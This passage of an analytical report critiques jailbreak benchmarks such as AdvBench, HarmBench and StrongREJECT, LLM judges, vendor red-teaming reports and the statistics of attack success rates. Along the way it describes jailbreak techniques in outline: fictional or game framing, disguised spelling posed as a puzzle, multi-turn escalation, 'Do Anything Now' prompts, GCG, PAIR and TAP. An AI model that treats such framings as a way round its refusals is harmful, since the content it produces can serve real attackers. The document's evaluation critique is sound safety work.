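Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse these prompts largely because of their alarming words, and much less because of their harmful goals. This conclusion holds only if rewriting the prompts changed only their wording.

GPT-5.1 also had instructions to move each request into a fictional or abstract setting, such as a video game. Setting a harmful request inside a story is a familiar jailbreak, and it might work even with the alarming words left in. The rewritten requests can also be much longer. Some of the examples GPT-5.1 had to imitate turn one sentence into a paragraph that asks for details missing from the original.

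Golchin and Wetter tested all these changes together. Two more versions of each prompt would have helped to separate their effects, one with neutral wording in a real-world setting and one with the original wording in a fictional setting. If the neutral version succeeded nearly as often as the full rewrite, the case against overt wording would be strong, but if the fictional version did, the study would mainly show that fictional framing still works.

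The malicious intent is also hard to preserve in rewriting. If a request mentions not getting caught, the model can infer that the user plans to commit a crime. Without that phrase, and with a game as the setting, the same request could come from a game designer. The rewriting therefore brings back some of the ambiguity that Mazeika and colleagues tried to keep out of HarmBench. Golchin and Wetter know that the purpose is malicious because they began with a malicious prompt, but the target model receives only the new text.

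The responses can still be harmful, because an attacker can use a plan written for a game if it would work in real life. But a model might answer because it failed to recognise the purpose, or because it recognised it and complied anyway. A developer would need different fixes for these two failures, but the ASR is the same for both.

In the notation of the first section, the rewriting is an attack τ, and the 3.86% is the baseline with no attack. A strong jailbreak normally raises the ASR far above the baseline. In Chao and colleagues' tests, an attack that combined a fixed template with random search succeeded on 90% of JailbreakBench's prompts against Llama 2, and that result is not evidence that the prompts are badly worded. Golchin and Wetter's experiment does show that a low ASR on the plain prompts does not reliably predict how a model will respond when the same goal is disguised. To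 show that the wording in particular is the cause, they would need the missing comparisons.

They also suggest that AI companies' internal safety tests probably have the same weakness, because those companies, too, had described the models as reasonably safe. This inference is weaker, because a company could use well-worded prompts in its own tests and still miss this attack, or could mean something narrower by "safe".

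### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the responses, so it may in effect have been grading its own work. Hiding the rewritten request from the judge limited this problem. The judge had only the target's response and a short description of the original goal, so a response that had drifted to another subject should have received a safer rating.

However, the judge had different instructions for the two versions. For rewritten requests, it had to consider every plausible way to adapt fictional or abstract material for misuse, which makes an "unsafe" rating more likely. A response could also count as practical even if it needed some reinterpretation first. The practicality test had little effect. On AdvBench, 88.16% of the responses to the first rewrite were unsafe, and 87.54% were both unsafe and practical. The change of instructions probably matters less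 for the original prompts, since most of the responses were refusals, which any sensible judge would call safe.

Golchin and Wetter checked the judge against three human experts on 100 randomly chosen responses. It agreed with the expert majority 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality. The experts agreed with one another less often, on average 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality.

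Those figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the responses fell into the same class. If 88% of them were unsafe, a judge that labeled everything unsafe would be right 88% of the time. Golchin and Wetter cite this imbalance as their reason for not reporting Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They don't report how often the judge labeled safe responses unsafe, the error that would inflate the ASR.

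Still, errors of this size can't explain the result. If every disagreement about safety were a false alarm and the same proportion held throughout the study, the ASR on AdvBench would fall from about 87% to 77%. At the low end of the 95% confidence interval for agreement (83%), it would fall to about 70%, still far above 3.86%.

The judge and the experts, who sorted responses into the same categories, may have been too generous about what counts as useful to an attacker. In later rounds of the experiment, GPT-5.1 rewrote the failed requests again, and after the third version Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ASR of 100% on AdvBench. The judge had therefore accepted an answer to each of the 207 prompts, probably including some that Souly and colleagues would have rejected as vague or unanswerable. The rewriting may have made those prompts answerable, or the judge may have been lenient. Running the same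 judge on responses to innocent questions about game design would show how often it raises false alarms.

Golchin and Wetter both work at Labelbox, which sells data services to AI developers and stands to gain if its customers decide that free public data is inadequate. Souly and colleagues hired their five human raters through Labelbox. Golchin and Wetter's employment is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, and they have made that easier by publishing their instructions and settings. A repeat would also need to test today's leading models, which are newer than the ten in the study. Newer models may do better, because Golchin and Wetter shared their findings with the developers and worked with them on improvements.

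### Which way the ASR moves

In an invented example, a target receives a set of 100 prompts with several of these defects, and no attack is used. Two judges score the answers. One is a keyword rule, and the other is stricter and counts only answers that are both useful and harmful.

| Type of prompt | Number | What the target does | Successes, keyword rule | Successes, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
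| Distinct harmful requests | 50 | Answers 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Near-copies of one harmful request | 30 | Refuses all | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible requests | 10 | Gives useless responses | 10 | 0 |
| Permitted requests | 10 | Answers all | 10 | 0 |
| **ASR** | **100** | | **30%** | **10%** |

A cleaned-up set would have 51 prompts, with the 50 distinct requests and one copy of the repeated one. The target would answer 10 of them, for an ASR of about 20%. On the flawed set, the ASR is too high with one judge and too low with the other.

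Suppose a new attack's only effect is to make the target answer the repeated request. The ASR rises by 30 points on the flawed set with either judge, and by two points on the cleaned-up set.

Overt wording affects how the target responds rather than how the results are counted. It makes refusals more likely when the tester sends the prompts unmodified, which lowers the baseline success rate. An attack that disguises the wording then appears more effective than it would with subtler prompts. A vendor that sells red-teaming can therefore report a large rise from a low baseline. A vendor that sells guardrails can report that its filter blocks nearly all of the unmodified prompts, which is easier when they contain many words the filter can look for.

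Published results often make it hard to separate the effect of better prompts from that of a better judge. GCG, the automated attack for which Zou and colleagues created AdvBench, did somewhat worse on JailbreakBench than in earlier reports. Chao and colleagues attribute this mainly to more challenging prompts and a more conservative judge. Their own figures suggest that the judge mattered more, because GCG's success rate was only three points lower on the new prompts than on those from AdvBench (80% compared with 83% against Vicuna, and 47% compared with 50% against GPT-3.5). The comparison is imperfect because JailbreakBench includes only 18 AdvBench prompts, which Chao and colleagues had screened for repeats and impossible requests.

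StrongREJECT's filter removed repeats and unanswerable prompts, but it may have increased the share of overtly worded ones. It also removed any prompt that one of its test models answered, which favours overt wording if models refuse blunt requests most readily. The results of the rewriting experiment fit this explanation, since StrongREJECT had the lowest average ASR of the three sets before rewriting and the highest afterwards. Grok 4 alone accounted for more than half of the 3.54% average before rewriting, and the other nine models answered fewer than 2% of the original prompts on average.

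## What vendors disclose about the prompts they use

In eight vendor reports from 2025 and 2026, only two companies took their harmful prompts from a named public set. The others wrote or collected their own, generated them with software, or did not say where the prompts came from. None of the eight published the exact prompts behind its headline figure.

### Levels of disclosure

A vendor's disclosure can range from nothing about its prompts to a complete record of the test, and each extra detail lets outsiders check something new.

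| What the vendor publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompts | Compare the models in the vendor's table, on trust |
| A count and a list of topics | See roughly how broad the test was and turn percentages back into numbers of prompts |
| The name of a public set | Read the sort of prompts involved and run a similar test |
| The exact prompts | Look for duplicates and permitted requests, and repeat the test without the attack |
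| The prompts, the finished attacks and the responses | Check every verdict and recalculate the rate with another judge |

An outsider who has the exact prompts can repeat the baseline but not the attack, because the transformation τ is still missing. Finished attack prompts solve this, since anyone can resend them without knowing how the vendor made them. Saved responses are useful for longer. After an AI company updates or retires a model, a critic can still reread its old responses and decide whether they were really harmful. JailbreakBench's public archive provides this level of disclosure.

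The levels apply only to prompts. A vendor can name its prompt set and still keep the attack, the judge or even the target secret.

### A public set without the list of prompts

Cisco tested DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 in January 2025. The testers came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security firm that Cisco had bought. According to Cisco, they drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench's 400 text requests and ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on them. The algorithm worked on all 50, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

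Cisco charted the results for five other models. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives 26% for OpenAI's o1 and a range of 36% to 96% for the other four. The algorithm succeeded on 50 prompts with R1, 48 with the next weakest model and 13 with o1. Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models. That is fair for o1, but R1 and the next weakest model differ by only two prompts, a gap that another random draw of prompts could easily erase.

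Because Cisco named HarmBench as its source, readers can look up the benchmark's requests and test their own sample, but they can't tell which 50 Cisco used. Listing the item numbers would have identified them without revealing anything dangerous, since the requests were already public.

The list would also clear up how the test reached a 100% success rate. A random sample of 50 HarmBench prompts should include about 12 copyright requests, which count as successes only if the output matches the protected text. For the attacks to reach 100% by that standard, R1 would have had to reproduce protected text for every one of those requests.

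Cisco may have used a looser standard. It detected refusals automatically, had people check the jailbreaks, and reported that R1 gave an "affirmative answer" to every prompt. A model that agreed to recite a novel and then made up the text might count as jailbroken under that standard.

Cisco's summary mentions six categories of harm, while its methods section mentions HarmBench's seven. The sample may have had no copyright requests. If so, the team must have left them out on purpose, because a random draw from all 400 requests would miss all 100 copyright ones less than once in a million tries. A small category could have been missed by chance, with a probability of about 3% for one with 25 requests. The "six" could also be a mistake.

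Cisco disclosed less about the attack than about the prompts. It did not name the algorithm, but said the method went beyond the team's earlier work on Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an automated attack, and promised details in a later post. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of requests for which the algorithm found a jailbreak, but Cisco did not report how many attempts it allowed. The assessment cost less than $50. The team set the models to their least random setting to make the responses reproducible, but others would need the attack prompts to reproduce them.

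Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might have weakened the model's safety. The test could not have shown this with any set of prompts, because the six models differ in many ways besides training. Several readers made similar objections in the comments. The post recommends third-party guardrails, and Cisco says the testing method resembles the one in its product AI Defense. By 2026 Cisco had switched to its own prompt bank for the 15-model comparison by Conley and Chang, so outsiders could no longer look up the source of the prompts.

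### A count, four topics and one example

SPLX published *GPT-5 Under Fire* on 8 August 2025, a day after OpenAI released GPT-5. It reports the model's results from "1,000+ attack scenarios" in each of three setups. The first had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a business normally gives a model before users write to it). The second had a basic safety prompt, and the third had a prompt strengthened by SPLX's "Prompt Hardening" software.

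SPLX listed the four areas that the scenarios covered and showed one example, a request with disguised spelling presented as a decryption puzzle. It did not describe a judge, publish the system prompts or say how many scenarios each area had. It ran the tests on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

| Model and system prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Trustworthiness | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
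| GPT-5, none | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | not given | 1.74 |
| GPT-5, basic | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 100 | 43.06 |
| GPT-5, hardened | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 100 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o, none | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | not given | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | not given | 72.03 |
| GPT-4o, hardened | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | not given | 98.82 |

SPLX claimed that its hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels". But GPT-5's overall score was slightly lower with the hardened prompt (55) than with the basic one (57), and its safety score fell by more than five points, though security and business alignment improved. A plain average of the four areas would have risen from about 61 to 69, so SPLX must calculate the overall score another way, which it doesn't explain.

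SPLX says business alignment includes refusing tasks outside the model's domain and not promoting competitors. A model with no system prompt has no domain or competitors, so it has little chance of passing such a test. Both models scored close to zero without a system prompt. SPLX called GPT-5 in this state "nearly unusable for enterprise", but some of the failures may come from scenarios that no model could pass, and outsiders can't tell how many without seeing the scenarios.

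GPT-4o's security score is also odd, since it fell from 81.95 to 52.37 when SPLX added the basic safety prompt. Perhaps a system prompt gives attackers something to extract. But GPT-5's security score rose sharply with the same addition, so this can't fully explain the drop.

In an interview for CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), SPLX's chief technology officer, Ante Gojsalic, called GPT-5's results "terrible" and suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft had probably run tests with little relevance to industry. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongREJECT, a different prompt set from SPLX's. OpenAI and SPLX could both be reporting their results accurately, because StrongREJECT contains mostly blunt requests for harmful content, while SPLX's scenarios also cover data leaks and off-topic tasks. Outsiders can run StrongREJECT's prompts on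 GPT-5 but can't run SPLX's.

The cloud security company Zscaler bought SPLX three months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection* (2025). Zscaler wanted SPLX's automated red-teaming, among other capabilities.

### A procedure that anyone can run

Promptfoo makes an open-source tool for testing AI applications. It started testing GPT-5.2 less than half an hour after OpenAI released the model on 11 December 2025. It published the configuration file and the command it used. Its *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) says the test took about 30 minutes on a laptop.

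The configuration file lists 43 "plugins", each of which generates prompts for one risk. Twenty-five cover harmful content such as weapons, drugs and harassment. The other 18 cover bias, privacy, politics, impersonation and similar matters, so the headline rates also reflect these other risks. Promptfoo sent the prompts directly as a baseline, then used two attack strategies. The Meta strategy rewrites the request as a single message. The Hydra strategy builds up to the request over a conversation and adapts to the model's replies.

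| Strategy | ASR, no reasoning | ASR, low reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% (9 of 210) | 5.2% |
| Meta | 61.0% (122 of 200) | 55.1% |
| Hydra | 78.5% (161 of 205) | 61.8% |

Promptfoo first ran the test with GPT-5.2's reasoning switched off. It added results with reasoning set to low the same day.

A model graded each response against OpenAI's stated safety policies, using instructions written for that plugin. People also reviewed the results for the most serious topics, such as weapons and child exploitation.

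Promptfoo's post says the first run used 4,229 probes, its term for individual attempts. These seem to be variations on roughly 210 requests, because the baseline has 210 attacks across 43 plugins, or about five for each, and Promptfoo says the baseline used the same underlying prompts as the jailbreaks.

Promptfoo groups related probes into an "attack" and counts the attack as a success if any probe works, which affects the comparison with the baseline. If each baseline attack was a single probe, the other 405 attacks averaged about ten probes each. Even with no jailbreak, ten independent tries with a 4.3% chance of success each would succeed at least once about 36% of the time. Repeated tries at one request are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller, but some of the rise from 4.3% to 78.5% may come from the extra tries. A baseline with ten direct attempts per request would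 show how much.

Readers can find such problems because Promptfoo published its counts and method. They can also rerun the test, but they won't get the same prompts, because the tool generates them during the run. The published command also downloads the latest version of the software, which may have different plugins or grading instructions. A rerun can show whether GPT-5.2 is still easy to jailbreak with new prompts, which is in some ways a tougher check than repeating the old ones. But it can't show whether Promptfoo graded the original 161 Hydra successes correctly. Promptfoo described four of the harmful outputs, withheld others as too dangerous, and offered the full report on request.

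Promptfoo pointed out that in OpenAI's own tests with StrongREJECT, a public prompt set, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878, down from 0.976 for its predecessor, and that OpenAI had acknowledged "a regression in some cases". These results support the claim that GPT-5.2 was weaker than the model before it in some respects, but they don't show whether the 78.5% figure is right.

Promptfoo was independent when it ran the test. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company, subject to closing conditions. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised that the tool would stay open source and keep supporting models from many providers. By June OpenAI was winding down its own testing product, Evals, and had a guide recommending that users move to Promptfoo.

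The purchase gives Promptfoo a different conflict of interest from most vendors', because OpenAI benefits when its own models look strong and its rivals' look weak. A public configuration offers some protection, because a competitor can run the same test on every model and publish the results.

### When the name of the set isn't enough

Unit 42 also used a public set when it compared the guardrails of three cloud platforms in early 2025. The 123 malicious prompts in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* come from JailbreakBench. Unit 42 says it started with 300 prompts and kept those that had already produced successful jailbreaks, so the results may not apply to the original 300.

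The figure of 300 is larger than JailbreakBench's standard set of 100 prompts, but it matches the 300 human-labelled examples that Chao and colleagues used to choose their judge. Unit 42 says its 123 successes were "determined by human evaluation", which suggests that its prompts came from this collection. If so, they are ready-made attacks built from AdvBench requests rather than JailbreakBench's own, and a reader who repeated the test with the standard 100 would be using the wrong prompts.

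Unit 42 was more precise about the harmless prompts, which it used to measure how often the guardrails block innocent users. It named four datasets, covering photography, general knowledge, mathematics and Python code. It also added harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about the term "kill switch", but did not say how many.

Unit 42 also withheld the names of the three platforms to avoid biasing readers, though it did disclose that it set every filter to its strictest level. Without the names, even a customer who had the full list of 123 prompts could not repeat the test on the same products or use the results to choose between them.

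### The same models with different prompts

Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risk, tested some of the same models as Cisco at about the same time. Its *Grok-3 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* used 37 jailbreak prompts from its "proprietary datasets" and from published research. The company named three well-known prompt families, including "Do Anything Now", but did not list the 37 prompts or say how many were private. A language model sorted the responses, and experts checked them.

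| Model | ASR, Cisco (50 prompts) | ASR, Holistic AI (37 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 68% |
| OpenAI o1 | 26% | 0% |

Cisco and Holistic AI both found R1 much weaker than o1, and this agreement is more informative than either company's percentages. Their attack success rates differ by 26 points for o1 and 32 for R1. Holistic AI's lower rates are unsurprising, because its list included jailbreaks that had been circulating for years, while Cisco's algorithm searched for prompts that worked. But the base requests, the judges and perhaps the versions of o1 also differed (Cisco's methods section mentions o1-preview). Nobody can say how much each difference contributed, because neither list of prompts is available.

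Holistic AI gives enough numbers to show how the mix of prompts changes the headline figure. Its *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library* rates 89% of DeepSeek R1's responses as safe (210 of 237). R1 resisted only 12 of the 37 jailbreaks in the set, but it answered 198 of the other 200 prompts safely. A vendor could truthfully report either that 89% of R1's responses were safe or that about two-thirds of the jailbreaks succeeded.

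Holistic AI tested xAI's Grok-3 on only the 37 jailbreak prompts, leaving out the other 200, because xAI did not yet offer automated access to the model. The library therefore lists Grok-3 with one safe response out of 37, beside Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 237 out of 237. The two models are comparable only on the jailbreak prompts, all 37 of which Claude resisted.

### Large numbers with little behind them

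TELUS Digital is a technology company that sells AI testing under the name Fuel iX. Its 2026 benchmark report, *620,000 AI attacks*, covers 34 models and 15 categories of attack, with attack success rates from 1.3% to nearly 93%. The public summary includes no prompts and doesn't identify the judge, and readers have to request the full data through a form.

The summary doesn't make clear how many different attacks there were. A chart caption mentions 750, which would be 50 per category if TELUS Digital divided them evenly. The 620,000 evaluations across 34 models come to about 18,000 per model, or about 24 for each of the 750 attacks. Each attack may have run about 24 times, or the total may include separate conversation turns or earlier rounds of testing. Repeating an attack helps measure how consistently a model resists it, but doesn't increase the number of different attacks tested.

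TELUS Digital also appears to count some partial refusals as successful attacks. Its ASR includes responses in which the model declines at first and then keeps discussing the topic, for example by offering related information. This rule is defensible for a company worried about its customer service chatbot, but it could also count a response that refuses to help with fraud and then explains how to report it. Publishing a few responses would show which ones TELUS Digital counts.

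TELUS Digital's *GenAI safety (GAS) model benchmark* (2026) promotes the benchmark by criticising tests that use a fixed set of prompts in laboratory conditions. TELUS Digital instead set the models up as business assistants, which is an advantage for business customers. The page also describes the results as "Not vendor claims", although TELUS Digital is the vendor.

F5 publishes even less about the prompts it uses for its monthly ranking. When it launched its leaderboards, F5 (2026) called them "standardized, monthly-updated benchmarks". Its July 2026 post covers 55 models but gives neither the prompts nor their number. Readers can calculate a count of successes from Holistic AI's results but not from F5's, because F5 reports a composite score.

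The one success rate in the July post, 71.3%, comes from a study in which outside researchers wrote 40 short stories with harmful procedures in the plot and tested them on 26 models. The models that resisted this attack best also lead F5's own ranking, which F5 takes as evidence that its score "measures something real". The agreement is some evidence of that, because F5 didn't run the test. Future agreement will be weaker evidence, because F5 added the attack to its own suite that month and its scores now partly depend on it.

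### Publishing the weaker attacks

Lakera, which sells security for generative AI, released far more than the other vendors. Its researchers worked with colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute to build b³, a benchmark that tests the language models inside AI agents, which can use tools and read outside documents. Most of its attacks try to make an agent do something its owner wouldn't want, such as leaking data, and only some try to get forbidden content.

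Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, collected the attacks through a game. They invented ten applications, each with three levels of defence, and invited 947 people to break them. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (under 6%) succeeded. The researchers then:

1. sent every successful attack to each of the seven models in the game;
2. averaged its scores across models and repeated runs;
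3. kept the best seven for each application and level, or 210 in total.

The test ran each application's 21 attacks five times at each of the three levels against all 34 models in the final ranking, producing 3,150 responses per model. A rule written for each scenario scores each response from 0 to 1, and the average is the model's vulnerability score.

Lakera published the scenarios, the code and a large set of the weaker attacks, but held back the 210 attacks that determine the ranking. The reasons Bazinska and colleagues give are that the strongest attacks could help real attackers and that a model developer could train against them to improve its score.

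The public attacks have an average score of 0.18, compared with 0.56 for the 210 private ones, so a model should look much safer in an outsider's test than in Lakera's. Bazinska and colleagues found that the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable when they changed how they selected the attacks, although the quality of the attacks mattered most. An outsider can use the public set to check how the scoring works and whether the ranking looks broadly right, but not to reproduce a particular score.

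Even partial disclosure helps when vendors disagree. TELUS Digital says bigger models are much harder to jailbreak, and that models with 10 billion parameters or fewer failed 86% of the time. Using Lakera's benchmark, Bazinska and colleagues found that larger versions of a model were not meaningfully safer than smaller ones with reasoning off, and only modestly safer with it on. Both findings could be right, since the two companies tested different attacks and perhaps very different sizes of model. A researcher could check by running more small models on Lakera's benchmark, but could not rerun TELUS Digital's test from its public summary.

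### The eight reports side by side

The reports in the table were chosen to show different kinds of disclosure, so the table can't show how common each practice is. "Not stated" means the public report or summary doesn't give the information, though the vendor may tell its customers more.

| Report | Source of prompts | Number | Items released | Attack named | Judge named | Product sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
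| Cisco, DeepSeek R1 | HarmBench | 50 | No | No, only related earlier work | Refusal detection and human check | AI Defense |
| SPLX, GPT-5 | Own | "1,000+" per setup | One example | One | Not stated | Red-teaming, prompt hardening, guardrails |
| Promptfoo, GPT-5.2 | Generated by its tool | 4,229 probes, from about 210 base prompts | No, but the configuration is public | Hydra and Meta | Model grader, with human review of serious topics | AI testing platform |
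| Unit 42, guardrails | JailbreakBench and four harmless sets | 123 malicious, 1,000 harmless | A few examples | By type only | Whether the filter blocked the text | Palo Alto Networks' AI security products |
| Holistic AI, Grok-3 | Own and published research | 37 | No | Three families | Language model and human review | Governance Platform |
| TELUS Digital, 34 models | Not stated | 750 attacks or 620,000 evaluations | No | Not stated | Not stated | Fuel iX |
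| F5, July 2026 ranking | Own library | Not stated | No | One | Not stated | F5 AI Red Team |
| Bazinska and colleagues (Lakera), b³ | Players of a game | 210, chosen from 194,331 | Weaker attacks only | By type | A scoring rule for each scenario | AI security products |

Some of these prompts are dangerous, which is a good reason to withhold them. Enkrypt AI, another red-teaming vendor, tested ten models on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics with what its announcement in CIO Influence calls a "novel dataset of 200 prompts". Few people would want a detailed set of such prompts online, especially with the attacks that worked. The argument is weaker for prompts about harassment or fraud, and it doesn't apply to a list of which HarmBench requests Cisco used.

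A vendor can publish its judge's grading instructions and error rate without helping an attacker, but three of the eight reports do not describe a judge at all. Cisco's test of open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), opens with a warning that the language model judging the responses may have produced false positives and false negatives. In the later 15-model test, Conley and Chang treat the mix of automated and human labelling as outside the scope of their report, so readers know that the verdicts may contain errors but cannot estimate how many.

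## Sample size, subsets and the mix of harms

Vendors often report an attack success rate (ASR) from a few dozen prompts. Cisco's comparison of DeepSeek R1 with other models used a sample of 50 HarmBench prompts, so the verdict on a single prompt moved a model's rate by two percentage points. Another random sample of 50 could have changed the rate much more.

### What 50 prompts can show

A confidence interval is a range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with a result. The underlying rate is the ASR a tester would get from an unlimited supply of similar prompts. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is a common choice for small samples. At the 95% level, its lower limit is the underlying rate at which a result this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which the same is true of a result this low or lower.

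The attack on R1 succeeded on all 50 prompts, which makes the lower limit easy to calculate. If the underlying rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of 50 successes in 50 tries is p⁵⁰. The lower limit is the value of p that makes this 0.025:

p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.93

The table gives the intervals for R1 and three of the other models. The 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

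| Target | Successes out of 50 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Next weakest model | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| OpenAI o1 | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

R1 did clearly worse than Claude and o1, since its interval starts far above the point where theirs end. The intervals for Claude and o1 mostly overlap. That alone doesn't rule out a real difference, but a standard test on 18 and 13 successes gives a p-value of about 0.28, which means that two equally resistant models would differ by at least this much in more than a quarter of such tests. The result is too weak to show that o1 is harder to jailbreak than Claude.

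A tester would need about 330 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 26% and 36%. Cisco spent under $50 on its assessment, so at the same cost per prompt it could have run all 400 HarmBench text requests for less than $400.

A success rate of 0% is uncertain too. All 37 of Holistic AI's jailbreak prompts failed against o1, but an underlying success rate of about 9% would also fit that result.

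These intervals account only for random variation in which prompts were drawn, not for judge errors, a model that answers differently on a second try, or requests unlike those in the prompt set. They also assume a random sample, which Cisco says it took. If a tester picks prompts by hand, the interval may understate the true uncertainty.

### Comparing models prompt by prompt

A tester who runs the same prompts on two models can compare them more precisely by looking at each prompt separately. Requests that are easy to jailbreak on almost any model, or hard on all of them, are little help in judging which model resists jailbreaks better. The useful prompts are those where the attack worked on only one of the two.

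McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two models' results differ. If the models are equally resistant, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. An 8-to-0 split in either direction would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a split like this in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They used 50 HarmBench prompts to test models made by merging the weights of existing ones. On one merged model, the automated attack GCG succeeded on eight prompts that had failed without an attack, and no prompt that had succeeded without an attack failed under GCG.

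Another of their comparisons shows that percentages can mislead. Two methods of repairing a merged model's safety left it with ASRs of 36% and 24% under GCG. The 12-point gap came from 18 prompts on which the two versions disagreed, split 12 to 6, which gives a p-value of 0.24. Ma and colleagues concluded that the gap was not a real difference in robustness. Under a different attack, the two versions were only one prompt apart.

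The same percentages would have been stronger evidence if the 12 prompts that worked on one version had all been among the 18 that worked on the other. The split would then have been 6 to 0, with a p-value of 0.03. An unpaired test gives about 0.19 in both cases because it ignores whether the same prompts worked on both versions.

Cisco didn't publish its results prompt by prompt, but if every model got the same 50 prompts, the totals limit how any two models could have differed. The split between prompts where the attack worked only on Claude and those where it worked only on o1 could be anywhere between 5-0 (p = 0.06) and 18-13 (p = 0.47). Even a 5-0 split just misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The attack worked on R1 for every prompt, so the totals give the exact split between R1 and any other model. R1 and o1 split 37-0, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. R1 and the next weakest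 model split 2-0 (p = 0.5).

Testers can safely publish a separate verdict for each combination of model, prompt and attack, since a grid of ones and zeros contains no harmful text. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* page has such a grid for six models and a set of AdvBench prompts.

### How duplicates shrink a sample

These calculations assume that prompts succeed or fail independently, which near-duplicates usually don't. In the extreme case, all the prompts in a group of duplicates share one fate. A set of n prompts, in groups of sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, then gives an estimate only as precise as a smaller number of independent prompts:

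effective size = n² / (m₁² + m₂² + …)

The squares come from the variance of the ASR. A group of m prompts that always succeed or fail together makes up a share m/n of the score, so it adds (m/n)² × p(1 − p) to the variance. The ASR on N independent prompts has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Setting this equal to the sum over all groups and solving for N gives the formula.

Suppose a set of 50 prompts contains 20 that duplicate one another and 30 that match no other prompt. The effective sample size is 50² / (20² + 30 × 1²) = 2,500/430, or about 6. A perfect score on six independent prompts has a lower confidence limit of 54%, compared with 93% for 50.

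The effective size is only six, although the set contains 31 different requests, because one of those requests accounts for 40% of the score. Deleting 19 of its 20 copies makes the set more informative, because the remaining 31 prompts then count equally. The effective size rises to 31, and the lower limit for a perfect score rises to 89%.

Real duplicates don't always agree, because a small change in wording can change a model's response. If ρ is the correlation between the results of prompts in the same group, the formula becomes

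effective size = n² / (n + ρ × (m₁² + m₂² + … − n))

With ρ = 0.5, the 50 prompts in the example count as about 10.

Duplicates could severely reduce the effective sample size of the full AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter's merge suggests that it contains roughly 51 groups of duplicates. If all the prompts in each group had the same outcome, the 520 prompts would count as at most 98 independent ones, and fewer if some groups were much larger than others.

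### The 50 AdvBench prompts

Researchers often use a 50-prompt subset of AdvBench because of duplication in the full set. The subset comes from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the PAIR attack. The paper called the subset "representative" and explained that the full set has many duplicates, but its appendix gives no rule for choosing the 50 prompts. The current version uses JailbreakBench for its main tests and reports the AdvBench results in the appendix.

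Two months later, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, used the subset, which they described as 50 requests in 32 categories, to compare their attack, TAP, with PAIR. Some of the team worked at Robust Intelligence, whose staff later ran the DeepSeek test for Cisco. Akbar-Tajari, Pilehvar and Mahmoody (2025), in *Graph of Attacks*, then used exactly the same prompts to compare their attack with the other two.

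Reusing a subset is useful because it rules out the choice of prompts as an explanation when results differ. When Mehrotra and colleagues ran PAIR on the same subset as the PAIR paper, its success rate on GPT-4 was 60%, close to the original 62%. On Llama 2 it was 0%, compared with 10% originally. That difference must come from the rest of the set-up or from randomness in the attack.

However, a whole line of research can depend on one small selection of prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP on 123 new prompts and got similar results. They generated these only after finishing their experiments on the first set, so that the new prompts couldn't influence the attack's design. But a language model wrote them as variants of the original 50, so they cover much the same topics. If variants succeed or fail together with their originals, the 123 prompts amount to at most 50 independent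 tests.

At least 23 of the subset's 32 categories have only one or two prompts each, so the subset is less broad than the number of categories suggests. It also inherits AdvBench's uneven mix of harms. For *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025), researchers manually sorted 150 prompts from AdvBench and two other sets, putting 111 (74%) under illegal activity or fraud, 27 under physical harm, 10 under hate, harassment or violence, and two under malware, privacy and other topics. The paper attributes the imbalance to AdvBench and one of the other sets. Other researchers give AdvBench's hacking requests a separate category, so many of those requests probably counted as illegal activity in this study.

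The 50 prompts therefore probably over-represent crime and deception, and they certainly over-represent short, self-contained instructions, since AdvBench has no contextual or copyright requests.

Some tests use even fewer prompts. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026) uses 12 tasks from AdvBench, three in each of four categories, following an earlier paper's selection. Two of the three fraud tasks are requests for help with identity theft, so that topic makes up a sixth of the set.

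### The case for and against small sets

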